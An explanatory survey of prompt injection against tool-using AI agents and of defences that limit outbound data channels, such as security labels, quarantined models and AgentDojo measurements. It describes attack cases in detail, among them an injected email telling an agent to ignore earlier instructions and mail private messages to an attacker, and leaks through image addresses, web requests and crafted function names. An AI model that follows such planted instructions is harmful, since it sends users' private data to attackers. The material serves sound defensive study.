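# What AI agents lose when they cannot send data out

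## What is an outbound channel, and why close it?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message. An outbound channel is any route by which an agent can move data to someone outside. Email is the obvious example, but there are many others, including some that look more like reading than sending. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of private data through an outbound channel. It is a particular worry with agents because outsiders who can get an agent to read their text can sometimes steer its actions, and so obtain private data without breaking into any computer.

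### The agent loop and prompt injection

Most agents run in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The developer's program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer in plain language or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer. The model only requests tool calls, and ordinary code carries them out or refuses to.

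Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The model requests a mailbox search, and the program runs it and adds the text of the emails to the conversation. The model then writes the summary and requests an email to the manager. Now suppose that one of those emails came from an attacker and contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The search adds that instruction to the conversation too. If the model follows it, the model makes a valid request to the email tool with the attacker's address, and the program sends the message. Costa and colleagues use this example. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo* (2024) has a broader version, in which the planted instruction is to send every email.

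In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. The attack works without any component malfunctioning, and the email tool does what its developer built it to do. The weakness is in how language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database engine can treat a given piece of input as data and never as a command. A language model has no such separation between data and commands. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

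### Three ingredients of a leak

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. The agent in the project example has all three capabilities, and so does nearly any useful office assistant.

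*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published by the security company Cato Networks in December 2026, describes three such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. The attacker sends an email, which the target does not have to open. When the target later asks Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, and private data leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft patched the three routes between September and November, and Cato knows of no real attack that used them. But criminals are working on the same idea, and the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt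 Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

Removing any one of the three capabilities would stop the leak. But access to private data is usually the reason for having the assistant, and an email assistant that reads nothing from strangers can hardly do its job. The ability to send data out is often the easiest of the three to give up, at least in part.

### Why not just detect the injections?

The alternative is to leave the agent's capabilities alone and catch malicious text before it does harm. Filters that classify incoming text catch crude attacks, but OpenAI concedes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that they usually miss more sophisticated ones, which look more like a con artist's lies to an employee than like computer code. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 read like routine follow-up on a company restructuring, and mentioned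 in passing that the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. It worked in half of the test runs. To recognise such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports that the ReLeak attacks also got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection.

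Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 5 model. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Still, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that no model they tested fully resisted a capable AI attacker that adapts, although the fixed attacks of older benchmarks no longer work on frontier models.

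How reassuring a 2% rate is depends on who can try and how often. Anyone can send messages to a mailbox at almost no cost, and an attacker can rewrite a message until one version works. This is why Willison calls 95% detection a failing grade in web security. If a rule in ordinary code blocks sending and covers the whole channel, rewriting the message won't get past it. David C therefore advises developers to put more weight on safeguards that constrain what the system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model.

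Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that contains a stricter version of the same idea. Under this rule, once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a tool call that changes something or sends data. Vendors have in effect accepted part of this argument. They promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of leaks Willison has collected since 2023, usually by closing the outbound channel rather than by improving the model's judgement.

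### The channels

Willison describes the ways out as "almost limitless". The main ones are these:

- Messages. An email or chat message to an outsider is the plainest case, but a message that stays inside a company can leak too. Willison (2024) points out that chat systems such as Slack fetch every link that someone posts, in order to show a title and a preview picture. An agent that posts a link with private data in its address has therefore sent that data to whoever runs the linked site.
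- Web requests, whether the agent opens a page, submits a form or calls another company's service. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, records a demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity. Text in near-invisible type on a web page led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's files and carry them out through its own browser.
- Remote images. If a chat window displays pictures from any address the model writes, the model can write an address with private data in it. Willison (2023) describes OpenAI's first attempt to fix this in ChatGPT, a check on each image before display. Three years later an image address was again one of the ReLeak routes.
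- File shares: saving a document where outsiders can open it, or giving an outsider access to an existing one.
- Code uploads. An agent that can read a private code repository and propose changes to a public one can copy from the first to the second.
- Shell commands. A shell runs any program on the computer, including programs that open network connections, so an agent with a shell has most of the other channels as well unless something outside the agent blocks them.

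Opening a web page can send data out, even though it seems like a harmless read. To fetch a page, a browser must send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and whoever runs the site can accept any text at the end of that address. An injected instruction can tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with the user's home address or the title of a confidential document added to the web address. The server records the request in its log, where the attacker can read it even if the page shows nothing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that this can happen in the background, while an image or link preview loads, so the user sees nothing. Restricting the agent to reputable sites helps only partly, because many of those sites have links that forward visitors to other sites.

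An agent that cannot change anything may still be able to send data out. A channel can also easily be documented as closed but remain open. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one lesson of ReLeak is that a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox, the environment that limits which files and addresses it can reach, failed.

### What a closed channel does not prevent

Closing every outbound channel stops data theft, but an attacker can still harm the user by corrupting the answer, even if nothing private leaves. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always choose that hotel. David C describes a CV with a hidden line telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

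An agent with no network access can also harm the user's own system, for example by deleting the mailbox or damaging a file, if it has the tools to do so. Partial restrictions leave some attacks possible. In an example that Willison takes from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent commits to emailing today's schedule to the boss before it reads the calendar. A malicious calendar entry then can't change the recipient, but it can still falsify the email's text.

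### Three ways to close channels, and what they cost

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and ordinary code checks the labels before an action runs. A second design uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and returns a restricted or hidden result, while the planner, the model that chooses the next action, never receives the text. The least selective approach removes network and write access, or limits the agent to an allowlist of destinations and commands.

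A strict rule would stop the agent from completing the project summary on its own, because the agent must read outsiders' emails and then send one. Either the summary never reaches the manager, or the program stops and asks the user for approval. Approval requests take the user's attention, and after enough of them the user may approve without thinking. A quarantined model requires more model calls, which take computing time and money. Someone also has to write the labels, rules and allowlists and revise them whenever the tools change.

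### How AgentDojo measures the loss

Much of the published evidence on unfinished tasks comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark from Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools, invented data, user requests and attacker goals.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Task–goal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
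| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The user tasks range from counting the day's appointments to paying a bill described in a file, and the longest need up to 18 tool calls. Each of the 629 security tests pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same setting. The injection is placed where an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

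After each task, a short piece of code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts, for instance to see whether the right bill was paid. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too. They report three scores: the task completion rate with no attack present, the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task correctly despite the attack and without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate, which is the share in which the attacker's goal is met.

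Attack success covers more than exfiltration, because the attackers' goals also include booking an expensive hotel and sending money away. With 97 tasks, a single task changes the overall score by about one percentage point, but it changes the banking score by more than six. The fair comparison is with the same agent without the isolation, since agents also fail for ordinary reasons. In 2024, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack.

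Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a crude form of isolation. Before reading any data, the model picks the tools it expects to need and loses access to the rest, so an agent that only has to summarise emails cannot send them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence fails when the choice of tools depends on data the agent has not yet read. It also fails when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. It would fail on the project summary for this second reason, because that task requires the email tool.

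Frontier models now resist the standard prompt injections, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a defence works. The task completion rate remains more useful because it measures how many legitimate tasks an agent can finish with its outbound channels closed.

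## How do security labels stop a leak, and why do they also stop honest work?

A security label is a small record that travels with a piece of data through a program. The technique is older than language models. TaintDroid, for example, used it to track private data through Android apps. In an agent, the program that runs the tools checks the labels, not the model, so an attacker who has fooled the model still has to get past that check. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES on this principle, and much of the later work starts from its rules.

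### What the labels record

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have written the data. In the simplest scheme, it has two values, trusted and untrusted. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted, while a web page or an email from a stranger starts out untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. It can also have two values, public and secret, but a list of permitted readers suits an office better, because a file open to the finance team may be closed to everyone else.

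Someone has to supply the labels. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out that many company systems already have these labels. Mail servers mark messages from outside as external, and document stores such as SharePoint record how sensitive a file is. For other tools, a developer can write the labels into the tool's description once.

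When an agent combines data, the program combines the labels and keeps every restriction. Anything made from trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. Labels can also list who may read the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a summary of two documents, one that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. The summary could reveal the contents of either document, so it may go only to B and C.

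The labels form a lattice, a set with an ordering in which any two labels have a join. The ordering, written ⊑, here means "is no more restrictive than". The join, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. So trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. A smaller set of readers is more restrictive, so {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. A full label is a pair such as (untrusted, {B, C}), and the program joins each half separately.

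Labels can be tracked much less precisely through a language model than through conventional software, where a programmer can trace which variables feed into a result. In a model, any word of the working text may influence any word of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a model an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that the answer carries the join of the labels on everything the model has read.

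### Two rules for tool calls

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out two rules, which they take from Costa and colleagues. Under the trusted-action rule, the program carries out a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context, before any untrusted text came in. Under the permitted-flow rule, the program sends data only if every recipient may already read it. Calls that change something must satisfy the trusted-action rule, and calls that send data must satisfy at least one of the two. Harmless reads always go ahead. (Opening a web page has to count as sending, since the address can carry data out.)

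Formally, let ℓ be the label of the decision to call a tool, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the call's arguments, such as a message's recipient and its text. The tool's policy sets a ceiling for each of them, π for the decision and π₁ to πₙ for the arguments. The program runs the call if and only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i.

Neither the decision nor any argument may have a more restrictive label than the policy accepts. For the decision, the trusted-action rule accepts labels up to (trusted, ⊤), where ⊤ is the most restrictive value. The context may therefore be secret to any degree, but it must be trusted. The same limit applies to any argument an attacker must not choose, such as the recipient. For the text of a message to recipients R, the permitted-flow rule accepts labels up to (⊤, R). The text may be untrusted, but the set S of people who may read it must include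 everyone in R, which is written S ⊑ R.

The permitted-flow rule on its own limits where a message can go, but does not stop an injection from triggering one. An attacker might get the agent to send nonsense to a colleague but could not get private mail sent to an outside address. The trusted-action rule on its own lets users disclose secrets on purpose. If a user asks the agent to send a confidential file to a lawyer, and nothing untrusted is in the context, the program treats the disclosure as intended. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can also require both rules, which gives stronger protection but blocks more actions.

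FIDES does not guarantee complete secrecy, even when every label is right. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit flows, in which parts of the data appear in the output, from implicit flows, in which the data determines what the agent does without appearing in the result. FIDES covers only explicit flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues accept this because ruling out implicit flows would in effect forbid almost any outwardly visible action after the agent has read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the weaker guarantee protects least where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in agents, and where an attacker can leak data efficiently through control. Under the stricter rule in *SPA* (2026), a step inherits the label of any secret or untrusted data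 that determines whether it runs, even if the step contains none of that data.

### How the rules block a harmless message

Suppose Ana asks her agent to read a conference venue's email about Friday's workshop and then remind her colleague Ben to bring the projector. The email is genuine and contains no injection.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
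| Ana makes her request | Trusted | Anyone | |
| The agent opens the venue's email | Untrusted | Ana and the venue | Allowed, as a harmless read |
| The agent tries to message Ben | Untrusted | Ana and the venue | Blocked |

The email arrives with the label (untrusted, {Ana, venue}), and the program joins that label into the context, which is now tainted. The model then requests a message to Ben with the text "Please bring the projector on Friday". None of those words come from the email, but the program cannot determine that, because the email was in the model's context when it wrote them. The request therefore gets the label of the whole context. It fails the trusted-action rule because the context is untrusted, and it fails the permitted-flow rule because Ben is not a permitted reader. The program has to refuse or ask Ana.

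A reply to the venue would have gone through, because the venue may read its own email. The reminder to Ben would also have gone through if the agent had sent it before opening the venue's email. The rules depend on the order of events and the list of readers, not on the content of the message. An attacker therefore can't persuade the program to make an exception, but the program also blocks the harmless reminder to Ben about the projector.

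### Why restrictions pile up

Nothing Ana's agent reads later will undo this, because the program keeps one label for the conversation so far and joins the label of each new message into it. A join can leave a label unchanged or make it stricter, but never looser. After one untrusted web page, the context stays untrusted, however many trusted documents follow. Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way. If B is the user in the earlier example, the first two documents leave B and C as permitted readers. If the agent then opens a file that only B and E may read, only B remains, and the permitted-flow rule blocks messages to anyone else.

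Security researchers call this label creep. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how cautious labelling in agents taints nearly everything that comes later, which blocks useful information and makes the agents worse at their tasks.

Starting a new session does help with FIDES, because FIDES erases its labels when a run ends (*MemLineage*, 2026). But some agents save notes for later sessions, and a note based on a malicious email is just as dangerous a week later. *MemLineage* therefore keeps the label attached to the saved note, and *SPA* also carries labels from one request to the next.

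That closes a gap, but label creep now continues after the session ends. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls a single label for a whole session sound but "unusable", because one excerpt from an untrusted web page makes most of that session's memory unavailable. It instead proposes labeling each stored item according to the passages that support it. This makes many of those items available, but the program has to match items to passages correctly. An attacker who writes text that makes the match unclear may get an untrusted item stored under a trusted label, which could not happen with a session-wide label.

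### Endorsement and declassification

Security labels never loosen by themselves, so loosening one requires a deliberate exception. In endorsement, a person declares untrusted data trusted. In declassification, a person or a rule clears secret data for release to someone who could not otherwise read it.

Ana could endorse the venue's email. In Kolluri and colleagues' agent, the program at first hides untrusted data from the model, and the agent can ask for an endorsement when it needs to read that data. If Ana agrees, the email enters the context as trusted, and the reminder to Ben satisfies the trusted-action rule. One endorsement can also replace several approvals.

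By endorsing the email, Ana gives up the protection against anything hidden in it. If she overlooks an injected instruction, every later check treats the attacker's words as trustworthy. Her mistake also reopens the outbound channel, because a trusted decision is enough to send data. *PerMIT* (2026) narrows this exception. The program displays the stored text and, if the person confirms it, makes a trusted copy of exactly what it displayed, while the original stays untrusted. The whole defence still depends on the person's decision to confirm.

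Costa and colleagues also allow a more limited kind of endorsement, which restricts the form of the data. A yes or no extracted from an untrusted document carries a single bit, far too little to hold an instruction, so a policy might let it influence an action that otherwise requires trust. The answer can still be wrong, and a false yes is all that a job applicant who hides a command in a CV needs.

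Declassifying data gives up its secrecy, and nobody can recall the data once it has left. Whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the recipient and the purpose, since an airline needs a passport number but a restaurant does not. For this reason, Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of their agent and have the user approve individual messages instead. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses an explicit rule for exceptions, under which the program allows an action only if the assigned task requires it and its target is authorised. The model may cite evidence, but it cannot clear a label by explaining why an action is safe.

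### Labelling less strictly

Another response to label creep is to stop assuming that everything in the context influenced the output. If the venue's email didn't influence the reminder to Ben, the reminder shouldn't need the email's label.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024. The program first runs the model on the full set of documents, C, and keeps the answer, y. It then takes a smaller set, C′, which contains only the documents with less restrictive labels, and tests whether the model still finds y about as likely. If U measures how well the model predicts the answer, the program accepts the looser label when

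U(y given C) − U(y given C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Finally, the program throws the first answer away, runs the model again on C′ alone, and returns the new answer with the looser label.

The last step makes the method safe because the answer that leaves the program comes from a run in which the model never received the excluded documents. The influence test is only an estimate, and a cleverly written document might distort it, but a bad estimate makes the answer worse without letting the excluded text into it. The guarantee does depend on correct labels at the start, which Siddiqui and colleagues assume.

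Their measurements are now out of date because they used Llama 2 models. In a small set of agent conversations, the method found a more permissive label in over 85% of cases. On pairs of news articles, the smaller model achieved 57% of the possible improvements and the larger one only 39%.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, adapted the idea to agents that call tools. Before each step, a screener picks the passages the step needs. The screener is either a second language model or a small network that uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. The program joins the labels of the chosen passages and blanks out everything with a more restrictive label. The agent's model then plans its next call from what is left. If the call breaks a rule, the program asks the user whether to allow it. In Ana's case, a good screener would pick only her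 request, so the program would blank out the venue's email and the reminder would go to Ben without needing an exception to the rules.

With a poor screener, the agent completes less work or needs more confirmations, but the blanking still prevents it from breaking the rules. Security depends on the labels, the policies and the tools. In one test, text labelled as the user's own contained a possible injection, and the system did not track it. Zhong and colleagues also describe how a secret can lose its private label by passing through two tools. If one tool may send private messages and another labels sent messages as public when it returns them, the agent can send the user a private note and read it back as public data.

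They tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no user present, so the program skipped any call that broke a rule. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention-based one, but results varied widely by setting. In the travel and workspace settings, the agent did slightly better than with no defence. In the Slack setting, it completed only 22% and 33% of the tasks with the two screeners. Many Slack tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents, so the screener can't leave the website out. Better estimates of influence would not help with those tasks, because the untrusted text does influence the action.

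The language-model screener also raised the average cost on the banking tasks from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds. The prices are out of date, but both figures roughly doubled because the design adds a model run before each step.

Štorek and colleagues instead measure influence by making small changes to a model's internal representation of a passage and calculating, in bits, how far the model's predictions for the next word shift. In their example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

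A computer-checked proof shows that the measure does not undercount the true flow for small changes: I ≤ GIF + o(τ), where I is the true flow, GIF is the measure, τ is the size of the change, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. But this holds only near one particular prompt, so it doesn't cover a change as large as swapping a harmless email for a malicious one.

A user may want the agent to act on an email, so a high number does not show that the influence is harmful, either. Štorek and colleagues use a threshold or another language model to decide whether it is. Their program does not blank anything out and run the agent's model again, so a misjudgement can let an attack through, whereas in Zhong and colleagues' system it would only stop the agent from completing a task.

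The new measure seems to be a better guide than attention. Using the five most influential word fragments, it separated hijacked AgentDojo runs from clean ones with an average score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attention scored 0.56. The gap narrowed with fifty fragments, where the new measure scored 0.91 and attention scored 0.84.

### Leaks without an injection

An agent can also leak private data without an injection attack. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied assistants that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders on that person's behalf. The attackers disguised their requests as ordinary shared work, so the agent disclosed records without recognising that it was doing so. One existing defence, a detailed set of instructions to check identity and ask for consent, still let out 44% to 76% of the private items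 under three such attacks. The instructions help only if the model notices that they apply, and the attacks were designed to keep it from noticing.

Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, puts the check in code outside the model. (They describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model, but in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary code enforces the policy too.) FlowSeal has three levels of label, with private records at the top, the agent's working text in the middle and outside destinations at the bottom. Once the agent has read a private record, whatever it writes inherits a label above the bottom level. The program intercepts every outgoing call and lets content c go to destination d only if

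ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The content must therefore have a label that the destination is allowed to receive, or a separate checker must find that it reveals nothing from a private record. The checker is a language model that sees only the relevant records and the proposed output, not the conversation containing the attacker's request. Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an unauthorised destination through these calls unless the checker makes a mistake.

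To see how much depends on the checker, they replaced it with one that always gives the same answer. The leak figures below cover one of the three attacks, and the honest tasks are requests that need no private information.

| Checker | Private items leaked | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Works normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |

When the checker always blocked, the labels alone determined what the agent could send, and it completed no honest tasks. The test was harsh because every recipient was unknown to the system and the owners of the records ignored all requests for permission. Still, the result is a clear example of label creep. Nearly all of FlowSeal's usefulness comes from the exception, which depends on a language model's judgement, although a much narrower one than the agent has to make. The checker's main weakness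 is that a reworded secret can slip past it. The study did not cover prompt injection, so the low leak rates don't show how well FlowSeal would resist an attacker who uses it.

FlowSeal also made the agent withhold records it should have shared. In a further test, where the owner would agree to share the records if asked, the agent disclosed 32.7% of them, compared with 61% to 86% under the prompt-based defences, largely because it asked for consent less often.

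## What can an agent still do if its planner never sees untrusted text?

Ana's agent could not remind Ben about the projector because its model had read the venue's email, and everything the model wrote afterwards carried that email's label. If the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, had never read the email, its context would have stayed trusted and the agent would have sent the reminder. But Ana also wants the agent to work with her emails, so some model has to read them.

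### Two models and a set of variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and has access to all the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, because the design assumes an attacker could take it over at any time. An ordinary software controller passes information between the models, runs the tools, and stores their results in named variables that the planner can use without seeing their contents.

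Willison traces a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The planner requests the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1, and the controller replaces the name with the email's text.
4. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
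5. The planner asks for a heading followed by $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen.

An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tool for sending anything. That model can still write a misleading summary, or one with a remote image that leaks data when the controller displays it. Willison therefore rules out generated links and images wherever untrusted text and private data might mix. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to paste a scrambled copy of their data into a website in return for a funny picture, and restrictions on the agent's tools won't prevent that.

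A quarantined model can leak less if it receives less. In *SPA*, the model has no memory of the plan. It gets one objective and the inputs for the current step, and it must reply in a fixed form. It can't ask what the planner meant, so the planner has to put everything relevant into the objective.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

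Hiding untrusted text from the planner protects its choice of tools but not the arguments it passes to them, even if the system is built flawlessly. In the design-patterns paper that Willison summarised in 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a planner that has the quarantined model find an email address in untrusted text, then uses the variable holding that address as the recipient of a message. The planner never reads the address, but if an attacker wrote the text, the agent follows its plan and sends the message to an address the attacker chose. The agent therefore still needs label checks, which could require a trusted recipient.

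### How much the planner needs to know

Costa and colleagues work through three requests that differ in how much the planner has to learn from the emails.

The user first asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. An agent with a single model breaks the trusted-action rule because it has read the emails by the time it calls the message tool. With variables, the planner calls the email tool, gets back a variable name, and passes that name to the message tool, so no model reads the emails.

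If the user wants a summary of the three emails instead, a model has to read them, but it doesn't have to be the planner. The planner calls the quarantined model to write a summary, then sends the variable that holds it. An attacker could still cause the summary to be blank, but could not add a recipient.

The last request is to create a calendar event if the sender of any of the three emails asks for a meeting. This time, the planner can't choose its next call without learning something from the emails.

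Costa and colleagues call the first two tasks data-independent and the meeting task data-dependent. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Let D be the set of possible starting states of the mailbox, calendar and so on, and let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if and only if

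⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

In words, at least one sequence must work in every state. Forwarding the emails qualifies because the message call refers to them by a name that stays the same whatever they contain. The meeting task does not qualify because the agent must create an event if an email asks for a meeting and must not create one otherwise, so no single sequence works in both cases.

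Costa and colleagues also sorted the 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand. Converted from their percentages, the numbers are:

| Setting | Data-independent, no reading needed | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

A planner that never read untrusted text could in principle complete about four fifths of the benchmark's tasks, if it handled the variables without mistakes. The remaining fifth is concentrated in banking and Slack, where users often ask the agent to read a file or a web page and do what it says. These proportions depend on the benchmark's choice of tasks, and real users may well ask for a different mix.

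### Letting a few bits through

For the meeting task, the planner needs only a yes or a no. Willison's 2023 post already covered this case. If the quarantined model must pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and safely pass it to the planner.

In FIDES, the planner specifies the form of the answer with its query, and the software that runs the quarantined model prevents any other form of output. The meeting task then takes five calls. The planner fetches the emails, has the quarantined model check whether they contain a meeting request, and reveals the yes or no. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. The planner sees that there is a meeting, but not its time or attendees.

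A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A text of n characters from an alphabet of m letters can carry up to n × log₂ m bits, so the limit grows with the text's length. The limits also add up over repeated questions, so ten yes-or-no answers can carry 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 cases.

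Limiting the length of untrusted text protects an agent much less than restricting the text to a fixed list of options. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could see an outside software library only as a formal list of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubted that this was safe. He gave the example of "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", a name that fits within the limit and refers to a command that deletes files. Thirty characters from the 26 letters and an underscore can carry about 143 bits, which is plenty for a short instruction in English.

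How far can an agent get on such thin information? Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents whose planners receive only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists:

- A shopping agent has to take customer reviews into account. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner gets the median of each score and the number of reviews.
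- A scheduling agent negotiates a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of standard time slots, which the planner compares with the user's calendar. A separate model, which never sees those messages, writes the reply.
- A bug-fixing agent works from reports that anyone can submit. The quarantined model converts a report into a type of bug, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspect passages given by file number and line number. From that list and a clean copy of the code, another model writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report picks one, and returns only its number.

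The bug-fixing design is the cleverest of the three, because the judge can use everything in the report but pass on at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Jacob and colleagues also keep lists short, so that an attacker can't spell out a message over many entries. Their general rule allows any whole number, on the grounds that a number cannot express a command. But a long enough number, unlike the scores from 0 to 10, can encode any text, although the planner would have to decode it before it could do harm.

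### What a false "yes" can do

A limit on bits restricts how finely an attacker can steer the planner, but a single wrong bit can still do serious harm. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading answers from their threat model. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call an attack that uses such answers "branch steering". The attacker gets the quarantined model to return a false answer, and the agent wrongly follows a path that the planner wrote for another case.

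An attacker often gains little by manipulating a quarantined model's answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department, with a separate quarantined model judging each file. A malicious file can trick the model into marking it as an invoice, but it can't affect how other files are judged, and the attacker could have planted a fake invoice instead. In the shopping agent, using the median also limits the attacker's influence, since one malicious review among many barely changes it.

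The danger depends on what follows the "yes". If the next step is a payment or a message containing private data, a false "yes" triggers it wrongly, though only with the recipient specified in the plan. The variables used after the "yes" can also be a risk. In the meeting task, the list of participants comes from the text of the email. If the calendar automatically emails each participant an invitation, an attacker who controls the list can send the event's contents out. Requiring participants to come from trusted data would prevent this, but it would also block most legitimate invitations.

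Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the meeting task breaks their strictest policy, because the "yes" came from an untrusted email. The task can go ahead only under a policy that endorses such one-bit answers.

### A fixed program or one step at a time

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, and FIDES both add labels to Willison's pattern. They differ in when the planner decides which actions to take.

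In CaMeL, the planner sees the user's instruction and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program in a form of Python before the agent reads anything, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes. For the meeting task, the program might look like this:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
if ask_quarantined("Is there a meeting request?", emails, yes_or_no):
    details = ask_quarantined("Extract the event", emails, event_form)
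    set_event(details)
```

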